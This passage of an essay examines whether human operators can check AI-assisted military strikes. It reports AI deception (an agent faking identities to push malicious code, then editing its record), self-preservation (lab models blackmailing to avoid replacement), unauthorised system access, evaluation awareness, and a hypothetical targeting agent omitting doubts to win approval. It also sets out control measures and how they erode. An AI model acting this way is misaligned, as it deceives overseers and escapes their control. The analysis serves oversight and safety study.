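In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created fake identities and pressed one of them to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

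The maintainer was in a position somewhat like an operator's, since an AI system tried to get a person's approval through deception. The refusal succeeded, but the maintainer could read the code itself, while an operator who sees only a summary of the evidence has nothing equivalent to read. As far as anyone has reported, the maintainer also didn't face a deadline of seconds or a superior who expected a yes.

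Other incidents in 2026 look more like confusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents shortly before Anthropic disclosed the first three. By the end of September, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had testified to the US Senate about patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

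Anthropic's search for such cases also shows how hard checking can be. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage of that search had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This result is reassuring, but the search relied on one Claude model to judge others, and models from the same company tend to share errors.

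Laboratory experiments offer similar but less realistic evidence. In 2025 Anthropic researchers placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where some models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had deliberately given them few harmless alternatives. Also in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. However, changing someone's view on a political issue is very different from persuading an officer to bomb a building.

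Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that "going rogue" is a useful description of the British tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker. Stokel-Walker adds that the institute running the tests had deliberately enabled internet access, disabled the developers' safety filters and misconfigured some of the instructions. Mitchell is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents harmful tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, replies that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Developers have still not managed to prevent this, although they have billions of dollars at stake.

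Mitchell may well be right about the cause, but it matters less to the operator than it seems. Suppose an armed force tells a targeting agent to maximise the number of approved strikes. If the agent learns that proposals with doubtful evidence get rejected, it may start to leave out the doubts. The operator then faces a system that pushes for approval and omits the reasons against it, even though the system has no plan to seize power. This is much easier to imagine with current technology than an AI coup, and ordinary commercial pressure could produce it.

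### Weak models, separate networks and watchful commanders

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI trying to take control could succeed today, and the most important is its limited ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that the company's tests have missed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

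In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

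For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They assessed the risk of catastrophe in general, not the risk to a targeting system. But if the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, and a weapon system bought this year may stay in service for decades.

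Separate military networks are another obstacle. An AI system that escaped from a company's test environment would still have to get into a closed targeting network and then understand it. This is a strong reason to think an attack from outside is unlikely, but it offers much less reassurance about a system that the armed force has installed itself, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

Many people see a military operation, so a system that needed a hundred false strikes would probably be caught. Commanders, lawyers, intelligence staff and pilots might notice that something was wrong, and an unexplained strike would lead to an inquiry. A single false strike might not be caught in time. The false report about the Chinese ship nearly led to an armed operation, apparently without anyone trying to deceive the US military. People who all rely on the same picture of the situation also provide fewer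 independent checks than people with separate evidence.

For these reasons, a deliberate AI takeover of an armed force is unlikely with 2026 models. The same arguments give less reason to trust a particular targeting system, because most of them concern what an AI could achieve on a large scale, while an operator has to worry about one strike.

### Separate sensors, signed orders and a wired stop

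Engineers can make sensors, orders and stop controls nearly independent of the system. All of these measures take money and time, and some make the weapon less useful in battle.

Even if a separate sensor is on a different aircraft, the system can still alter what the operator sees if the video passes through the same software on the way to the screen. The video needs to reach the operator by a separate route, and preferably a separate person should interpret it without knowing what the software concluded. That may double the cost of watching a target. It will also produce disagreements in which the software was right, and someone will have to spend time resolving them.

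An armed force that can't afford a second look at everything could check a random sample, chosen by people in a way that the system cannot predict. Suppose it checks 10% of targets and each check catches 90% of the false ones it examines. The chance of catching any given false target is 9%. If the system tries ten false strikes, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

Random checks are fairly good at exposing a campaign of false strikes but bad at preventing a single false strike. The most serious strikes, such as those against a nuclear power, therefore need an independent check every time.

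A digital signature can authenticate an order by proving that it came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. The key has to stay somewhere the AI system cannot use it, ideally on a device that a person carries. A valid signature does not prove that the order is lawful, or that the commander who signed it had accurate information. If the system has deceived the commander, the operator will receive a correctly signed order for a wrongful strike. Keys also get lost, and a unit that cannot authenticate an order in combat may be unable to defend itself.

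A hard-wired stop acts on the weapon without going through the system's software. On a ground-based battery, it could be a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit. On a distant drone, it would need a separate radio link and a receiver that the main computer cannot override, which adds weight and gives the enemy another signal to jam. An enemy who learned to imitate the stop command could halt every strike.

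The backup channel also tends to lose its independence. Commanders want one screen instead of three, and contractors can save money by sending the backup video through the main network. Each change looks sensible, and the loss of independence may go unnoticed for years because the backup matters only when the main system is wrong. Someone would have to keep testing whether the channels are still separate, for example by feeding a different picture into each during an exercise and checking whether the operator receives both.

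### Could the AI refuse instead?

If an AI system will do most of the work, its designers might train the system itself to refuse wrongful strikes. It would not get tired or fear a court martial, and it could examine every target. Forethought argues that human soldiers have been a check on unlawful power. If so, machines that refuse unlawful orders might preserve part of that check.

Anthropic makes much the same comparison in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which explains how the company wants the model to behave. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight by means such as lying or sabotage. Claude may decline to take part, like a conscientious objector, but should not secretly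 obstruct people who carry on without it.

That restriction is sensible, because an AI system that sabotaged operations whenever it disagreed with them would be hard to distinguish from one trying to take control. But Claude's refusal would usually fall short of a genuine refusal, because the strike can go ahead by other means. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an armed force might be using a model that follows different rules.

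In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws, a standard that depends less on a company's values. Two of them write in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that before a state gives AI agents official power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado's evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), finds a possible precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

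Like the soldier's duty to disobey, the proposal would help most with orders that are plainly illegal and much less with misidentified targets. In contested cases, such as the boat strike of September 2025, it's not obvious whose reading of the law a machine should adopt.

Verifying how a model will behave is also hard, because it may refuse every unlawful order in a test and behave differently when it recognises that the situation is real. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

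An AI refusal could still be useful alongside the operator's. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the operator caught 10 of the 20 wrong ones. If a separate AI system also caught half, and its misses were unrelated to the operator's, together they would catch 15. They would also mistakenly refuse about 96 of the 980 right proposals, up from 49. The gain would be smaller if they shared errors, and there might be none if the system that proposed the strike also held the veto. An AI refusal would be worse as a replacement for the operator's, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, and an armed force can retrain a model far more easily than change the minds of a thousand soldiers.

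### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over the company's refusal of a Pentagon contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began.

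On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

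The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The worry is reasonable. A unit under fire could lose people if its software stopped working over a contract restriction, and many citizens would object to a private company deciding which lawful operations their elected government may carry out. Anthropic answers partly on practical grounds, saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A supplier that believes this has a good reason to refuse before the contract begins, when refusing endangers nobody in the field.

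The dispute was over what a company would agree to, and no court had to decide whether Claude itself could decline a strike. The two positions are closer on that question than they look. A law-following model would refuse only unlawful uses, so it would be compatible with a contract for "any lawful use". The conflict would then be over who decides what is lawful, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to want to leave that decision to the software.

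As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Lin's ruling in Anthropic's favour left the military free to drop Claude and choose another provider. The Pentagon therefore did not have to respect Anthropic's refusal, because it could substitute another supplier. If the next company accepts the terms that Anthropic rejected, operators will get a system whose maker has already agreed to the use they might want to refuse.

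## Does it help to have many different operators?

A commander can replace an operator who refuses, much as the Pentagon could replace Anthropic. A varied pool of operators makes replacing a refuser harder or easier, depending on how many of them have to agree.

Suppose an armed force has ten operators, and each would refuse a particular wrongful strike with a probability of 0.1. If all ten must agree, a single refusal blocks the strike. The chance that at least one of them refuses is

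1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Suppose each of ten operators independently has a 10% chance of refusing. If any one of them can carry out the strike, it fails only when all ten refuse. The chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Both figures assume that the operators decide independently. If in half of cases all ten act as one, either refusing together or going ahead together, the 65% falls to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65% ≈ 38%

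The same calculation works for the rules in between:

| Approvals the strike needs | Chance it is blocked if operators are independent | If they act as one half the time | If they always act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Nine | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| Eight | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Six | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |
| One | Almost 0% | 5% | 10% |

Independence among operators makes a wrongful strike much less likely in the top row of the table. It makes one more likely in the bottom row, because a varied group nearly always includes someone willing to carry out the strike, while operators who think alike will occasionally all refuse. Most machine-mediated strikes need only one operator or one small crew, so they fall near the bottom of the table.

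Braver operators would not solve this problem. Even if each of the ten independently refused nine times out of ten, a commander who could ask them all would still find a willing one in 65% of cases. But if each handover takes ten minutes, two refusals may delay the strike long enough to save people in a car that is about to drive away, though they do little for people in a building.

### What a second opinion is worth

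A commander who gives a refused strike to someone else may sincerely see this as getting a second opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, where the operator refuses half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, a refusal raised the chance that a proposal was wrong from 2% to 17%. If a second operator of equal skill then approves it, and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds that it is wrong are

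(2 / 98) × (0.5 / 0.05) × (0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.107

which is a chance of about 10%, still five times as high as before anyone looked. It would take four approvals in a row to bring the chance back below 2%. A commander who stops at the first approval has therefore learned much less than it seems, and if the records show only the last answer, nobody will notice.

If one operator refuses a strike and the task goes to another, it would be better for the second to decide without knowing about the refusal, and for a third person to compare their answers and reasons. If an armed force required the refusal to stay attached to the strike, the second operator would know about it and might simply follow the first, or assume that the first was being difficult.

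### What makes operators alike

Operators who work hundreds of miles apart can still make the same mistake. The mistakes they are likely to have in common depend on what they share.

| What the operators share | What they may all do | A difference that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Misread the same shape, such as rakes that look like rifles | Someone who knows how people in the area live and work |
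| Unit | Go along with a strike so as not to let colleagues down | Someone from another unit |
| Screen and software | Believe the same false file | Someone with a separate source of evidence |
| Commander | Fear the same bad appraisal | Someone whose career depends on a different officer |

Operators who differ in age, sex or home town may still make the same judgements. If an out-of-date database entry still lists a clinic as a barracks, ten people from ten countries who read it will probably all make the same mistake. Background matters more when the evidence is accurate and the operators have to decide what it means, or whether they are willing to act on it.

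A pool of operators also tends to become more uniform over time, because people who dislike the work leave and commanders reassign those who refuse too often. A software update can have the same effect at once by changing what every operator sees. If an AI system assigned the tasks, it could get around any remaining differences by choosing operators who were unlikely to refuse.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

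Software engineers have measured how often people who work separately err on the same cases. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

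Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so one university's teaching could not explain them. Some of the mistakes were simple. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an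 angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other students.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. This alone can make operators fail together, even if they never communicate. Suppose half of all wrongful strikes are obvious, so that each operator misses 10% of them, and the other half are hard, so that each misses 90%. On average, each operator misses half. If their misses were independent, all ten would miss the same strike about 0.1% of the time. The actual figure is

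0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 17%

The exact numbers from the experiment don't carry over to operators. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. They also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong. All but one of those results were intermediate steps, so programs that failed together would not always have launched at the wrong object together. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements.

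The general finding probably carries over to operators, because the mistakes in the programs were human mistakes. Operators may well be more alike than the students were, since they can hear each other talk and often answer to the same superior. But some operator errors come from tiredness or brief distraction, and ten people are less likely to make these at the same time.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, but language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Language models often make the same mistakes, so an armed force would be unwise to count ten model-written versions of its targeting software as ten independent checks.

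### Two keys in each of two bunkers

The US launch procedure for Minuteman missiles, which carry nuclear warheads and stand in underground silos, combines a strict rule inside each crew with a much looser one between crews. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, gives the Air Force's account of it, and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at a control centre that is now a historic site. In outline:

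1. The president orders a launch, and a coded message reaches the launch control centres, each of which has a crew of two officers.
2. The two officers check that the message is authentic.
3. They enable the missiles with a code.
4. Both turn their keys at the same moment, which sends one launch vote. In the preserved centre the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.
5. A second vote has to come from another crew or from an airborne command post.

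A centre can also try to inhibit a launch, which helps stop a crew acting without orders. But several other centres together can override it if the launch is authorised.

A squadron has five control centres, and each can command all fifty of its missiles. Suppose every officer would independently refuse a particular order with a probability of 0.1. Either of a crew's two officers can withhold its vote, so a crew fails to vote in 19% of cases. But two crews' votes are enough to launch, so the launch fails only if at least four of the five crews withhold theirs. That chance is about 0.6%, and the airborne command post makes it even smaller.

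The officers are also less varied than the general population. According to Wiese, the Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

The votes require agreement that an order is valid, and they make it very hard for one officer, one crew or a forger without the codes to start a nuclear war. But nobody in the bunker has to judge whether the order is right, and the crew has little to judge it by. Describing the procedure to the U.S. Department of Defense, one missileer said, "We're authenticating. We're good." The former launch officer John Noonan told Global News in 2016, for *Why a nuclear mutiny against a President Donald Trump would likely fail*, that a crew has seconds to carry out the order and no time to wonder whether there is a good reason for it.

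This redundancy is deliberate, and there is a serious argument for it. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the missiles will fly even after an attack has destroyed some of the control centres. Bruce Blair, another former launch officer, told Global News that the redundancy also lets the system work around officers who refuse. If the Pentagon resisted, a president might be able to send the order through Strategic Command in Nebraska. Noonan thought it would be very difficult to bypass that command's head or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but a president could keep dismissing senior officers until one complied. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) proposes major changes to the protocol to constrain a president who seeks to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause.

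The history of the codes also shows how a two-person rule can weaken in practice. Blair (2015) writes that until 1977 the unlock code was eight zeros, already set on the panel, so crews needed no code from outside. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch the missile, but Blair quotes a 1973 technical manual that gives the setting. The command introduced real codes so that one officer could sleep while the other kept watch. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other.

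An armed force that wants to apply the two-person rule to drones should decide what the second person will check. If both people only confirm that the order is genuine, they will stop a forged order but not a genuine order to bomb a clinic.

### When soldiers refuse to fire on crowds

Armies facing mass protests show what can happen when an officer refuses an order and is replaced. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, the 38th went in under other officers, and in early June it took part in the killings. A military court sent Xu to prison.

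In Manila in 1986, refusals spread among forces ordered to act against a camp held by mutinous troops. Commanders loyal to President Ferdinand Marcos ordered marines to shell the camp, which had large crowds around it, but the marine colonel on the spot stalled. Helicopter crews ordered to act against the camp landed inside it and joined the mutiny. Marcos fled the country soon afterwards.

Researchers who compare such cases find that an army's make-up affects whether its soldiers stay loyal, though it can help either side. In *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010), Theodore McLauchlin argues that a ruler who favours one ethnic group in the army gains that group's loyalty but makes defection by the others more likely. Sharon Erickson Nepstad compares Egypt, Bahrain and Syria in *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013). Egypt's army did not save the president,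 while Bahrain's troops, mostly Sunni Muslims facing mostly Shia protesters, stayed loyal. Syria's army split, and many Sunni soldiers deserted while units dominated by the president's Alawite minority kept fighting.

Syria's mixed army produced thousands of refusals, but the government could send loyal units instead. The bottom half of the ten-operator table shows the same situation on a smaller scale. Holding a city still takes many soldiers, so widespread refusal can defeat a government even when some units remain willing. But a drone strike may need only one crew, in which case it can go ahead with one willing crew even if everyone else refuses.

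These comparisons are limited because researchers know most about the refusals that became famous, and because a soldier who deserts may be acting on conscience or just leaving the losing side. Soldiers at a barricade can also see whether the next platoon has lowered its rifles, while an operator alone at a console cannot see whether other operators have refused. Telling operators about each other's refusals could therefore matter as much as recruiting a more varied group.

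### One command for drones

The United States is planning a reform that could make its operators more alike. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also sets a deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics. The command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

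A shared career field would probably make operators' training more similar, and a single headquarters could give them the same software and the same view of what a good operator does. A joint command could also make it easier to reassign a task when an operator refuses. Today, if an Army operator refuses, a commander may have no quick way to give the task to the Navy.

This is only a possibility. The announced aims are mostly about equipment. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents the command as an answer to an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology, and the mission Vincent quotes is largely about building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems. Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*), which may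 preserve some of the differences between the services.

A separate profession of operators might make refusal easier. Specialists who spend years on the same systems learn where the software fails, and they may develop their own standards for which strikes to refuse. Much will depend on who appraises the operators and whether a commander is allowed to reassign a strike that an operator has refused.

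### The price of a veto

If one person can block any strike, one person can also block a justified defence. The figures from the 1,000 proposals show how quickly this cost grows, again assuming unrelated mistakes:

| Rule | Wrongful strikes blocked, out of 20 | Justified strikes blocked, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 10 | 49 |
| Two operators, both must approve | 15 | 96 |
| Three operators, all must approve | 17 or 18 | 140 |
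| Three operators, two must approve | 10 | 7 |
| Ten operators, all must approve | 20 | 393 |

Giving each of ten operators a veto stops nearly every wrongful strike, but also 40% of the justified ones. No armed force would accept that in a war, and people whom those strikes would have protected might die. Requiring approval from two of three operators stops as many wrongful strikes as a single operator does and cuts mistaken refusals from 49 to 7. However, it overrules anyone who refuses alone, even an operator who has correctly noticed that a barracks is now a clinic.

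Vetoes are also open to abuse. In the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any single member could end a session and void its decisions, and by the eighteenth century foreign powers were bribing members to do so. An enemy could likewise halt a defence by bribing or threatening one operator out of ten, or by jamming the link to that operator. An AI system could do the same by forging one refusal. Even without interference, if silence counts as a refusal and each operator is reachable 95% of the time, at least one of the ten will be unreachable in 40% of cases.

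The decision rule, like protection for people who refuse, can depend on how long the strike can wait. One approval should be enough to strike an incoming missile. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, one refusal could suspend the strike until someone outside the operator's chain of command has checked it against separate evidence. That reviewer could still approve the strike, so a mistaken refusal would delay the operation by hours rather than end it.

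The car that may be carrying a militant commander remains the hardest case, because suspending the strike may mean cancelling it. An armed force could reasonably give its operators a veto here too, but it would have to accept that some commanders will escape.

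## Can the remote pilot of a drone refuse?

A typical target for a large armed drone is a car that may be carrying a militant. Formally, the crew is in a strong position to refuse, because no missile leaves the aircraft unless the pilot pulls a trigger. But people in other rooms supply most of what the pilot knows, and they can often get someone else to carry out the strike if the crew refuses.

### Two people in a cockpit in Nevada

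The MQ-9 Reaper and the older MQ-1 Predator can circle above a target for many hours and carry laser-guided Hellfire missiles. Thompson describes how a strike works in *Cleared hot*, an article for the Air Force wing that flew both. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and fires, while an enlisted sensor operator in the next seat aims the camera and the laser. Analysts elsewhere often watch the same video and send the crew comments by text chat.

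Most of the wing's strikes were against targets that turned up during an operation. The crew reports what it has found to a joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft on behalf of the troops on the ground. The ground commander consults a military lawyer and a specialist who estimates the harm to civilians, then asks the first one-star general in the chain of command for approval. The controller then briefs the crew on the attack and clears them to fire. This takes between a few minutes and several hours. If the troops are in danger, a much more junior officer may make the decision.

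The satellite link adds a short delay. A radio signal needs about a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and come back down, so sending the picture to the pilot and the pilot's response back to the drone takes at least half a second. Video processing and ground cables typically bring the total to between one and two seconds.

The crew can still prevent a hit after launch, because the missile flies towards the laser spot and the sensor operator can move the spot to an empty area. The time available depends on how far the missile has to fly. In a strike described in Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, the missile needed about five seconds to reach a man on a motorcycle. Suppose it can't turn away in the last two seconds and the link adds a delay of 1.5 seconds. The crew would then have 1.5 seconds to notice a child, call out and move the laser.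 With a flight of 25 seconds, they would have 21.5. They also need an empty area within the missile's reach, which a crowded district may not have.

Thompson describes aborts both before and after release as orders from the controller. Either crew member can physically stop the attack without an order, though, the pilot by declining to fire and the sensor operator by making the missile miss. But they are looking at the same picture, and the sensor operator would have to defy an officer in the next seat.

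### One pair of goggles

The pilot of a small first-person-view drone sees through its camera and usually flies it straight into the target. The pilot can steer away until the last moment, with almost no delay. But the pilot has only one screen and perhaps ten or twenty minutes of battery, and often nobody else is watching. In Ukraine a second drone and a command post sometimes follow the attack, but few pilots have a lawyer or a team of analysts to consult.

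The drone's short battery life also makes it harder to refuse. Landing an armed drone is dangerous, so a pilot who finds a civilian at the target has a few minutes to choose another target before the battery runs out. The drone costs only a few hundred dollars, but the pilot still has a reason to hit something rather than waste the drone. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal near the ground, so the picture may break up just when the pilot is close enough to see who is there.

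Small-drone pilots have used this control in different ways. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Ukrainian crew stopped attacking a Russian soldier who gestured that he wanted to surrender, and guided him to Ukrainian lines. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians. Those operators could see their victims on camera and could have turned their drones away. More information or a better abort button would not have prevented the attacks, because the operators were willing to carry them out.

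### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were driving through Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, before dawn, a few miles from a US special forces team. A crew in Nevada tracked them with a Predator drone for more than three hours, and analysts in Florida watched the same video. The army captain who led the team had to decide whether to attack, though his team could not see the vehicles.

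Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the night from the Army's investigation. At 5:36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not a rifle, then told the controller that there were two "possible" children. The word "possible" did not appear in the analysts' messages as an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators.

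Soon after seven, the lead analyst wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the US troops to be outflanking them. The crew never passed this assessment to the controller. One analyst told investigators that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way".

But the pilot told investigators that treating the movement as a possible attack was "the most conservative call", because it kept American soldiers safe. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, took a conservative call to mean holding fire. The pilot's reasoning weakens the main advantage of teleoperation, which is that hesitation favours the people being targeted. A pilot who thinks that the people in the vehicles are about to kill American soldiers may see hesitation as the dangerous choice.

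By about half past eight, officers at the regional headquarters in Kandahar had doubts too. Their lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, advised that they had insufficient grounds for an airstrike. The vehicles were nearly 13 kilometres from the team and moving away, and he had seen nothing hostile in the video. The officers agreed to send helicopters to stop the convoy and search it.

The captain on the ground knew nothing about this plan. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, headquarters would have had to text the Predator crew, the crew would have had to radio the controller, and the captain would have had to turn on his satellite phone. The captain said he had told headquarters he was about to attack. The investigators couldn't confirm this, because the transcripts available to them stopped at 6:50. The officer on duty said headquarters would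 have stopped the strike if it had known.

Shortly before nine, two other helicopters fired on the convoy. The attack killed up to 23 people, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

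The Predator did not fire, so its pilot could not have prevented the strike by refusing to shoot, but he could have helped to prevent it by reporting accurately over the radio. There was plenty of time, and the right information existed in both Florida and Kandahar. But the analysts had no authority to stop the attack, and both their doubts and any message from Kandahar had to pass through a crew that wanted the attack to happen.

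A doubt easily weakens on its way from the analysts to the commander. If each of the three people between them passes it on without softening it four times out of five, the commander hears it in full only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). A captain in the middle of a raid has little attention to spare for the analysts' chat, but a rule that the crew must relay any report of children word for word would take almost no extra effort.

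The general in charge of US forces in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. Nobody faced a court martial, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The analysts may have had too little standing to insist. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that a civilian contractor oversaw them, and a contractor is poorly placed to overrule an Air Force pilot. Prejudice against Afghans can't be the whole explanation, because a drone strike killed two US servicemen in a similar way. An analyst in Indiana saw that muzzle flashes were pointing away from a group of Marines, but the strike went ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

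### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, a US strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next attacker. It had received more than 60 reports of threats in 36 hours, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. That morning a white Corolla arrived at a compound that the cell associated with the militant group ISIS-K. As many as six Reaper drones had been watching the compound, and the cell followed the car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was not a bomber.

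General Kenneth McKenzie told reporters that the car backed into a courtyard at 4:51 p.m. and a Hellfire missile hit it at 4:53 (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. McKenzie said it was "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions fit, because the cell had spent eight hours forming a view of the car but had only about two minutes to see who was in the courtyard.

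The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he gives the example of a computer bag that changed hands during the day. The cell found it suspicious because the airport bomber had used such a bag. The cell also mistook water containers for explosives. Hours of video of a man carrying bags and containers around a city would fit a bomb plot or an aid worker's errands about equally well, so more of it adds little evidence.

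A child was visible two minutes before launch to anyone looking for one, though Said called this "100% not obvious" in Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). A drone operator who spoke to Coffee or Die Magazine was angry and baffled by the Kabul strike, because every strike he had taken part in had "multiple eyes" on it. Many people were watching in Kabul too, but they were looking for a bomber, and the support teams could add context only through a secure chat.

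Apparently nobody objected before the launch, so the crew's authority to refuse was never tested. The only known warning came from the CIA. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency sent it after the missile had left the aircraft. Even if the sensor operator had heard the warning at once, the missile would still have come down in a residential district, where it might have killed other people.

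Criticism was also slow to get through after the strike. Military analysts saw possible civilian casualties within minutes, according to Common Dreams, but officials at first said there were "no indications" of any. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) explains that much of the detail came out only after the New York Times sued and obtained 66 redacted pages of an investigation. Said found no violation of law, and the two commanders who reviewed his report recommended no punishment.

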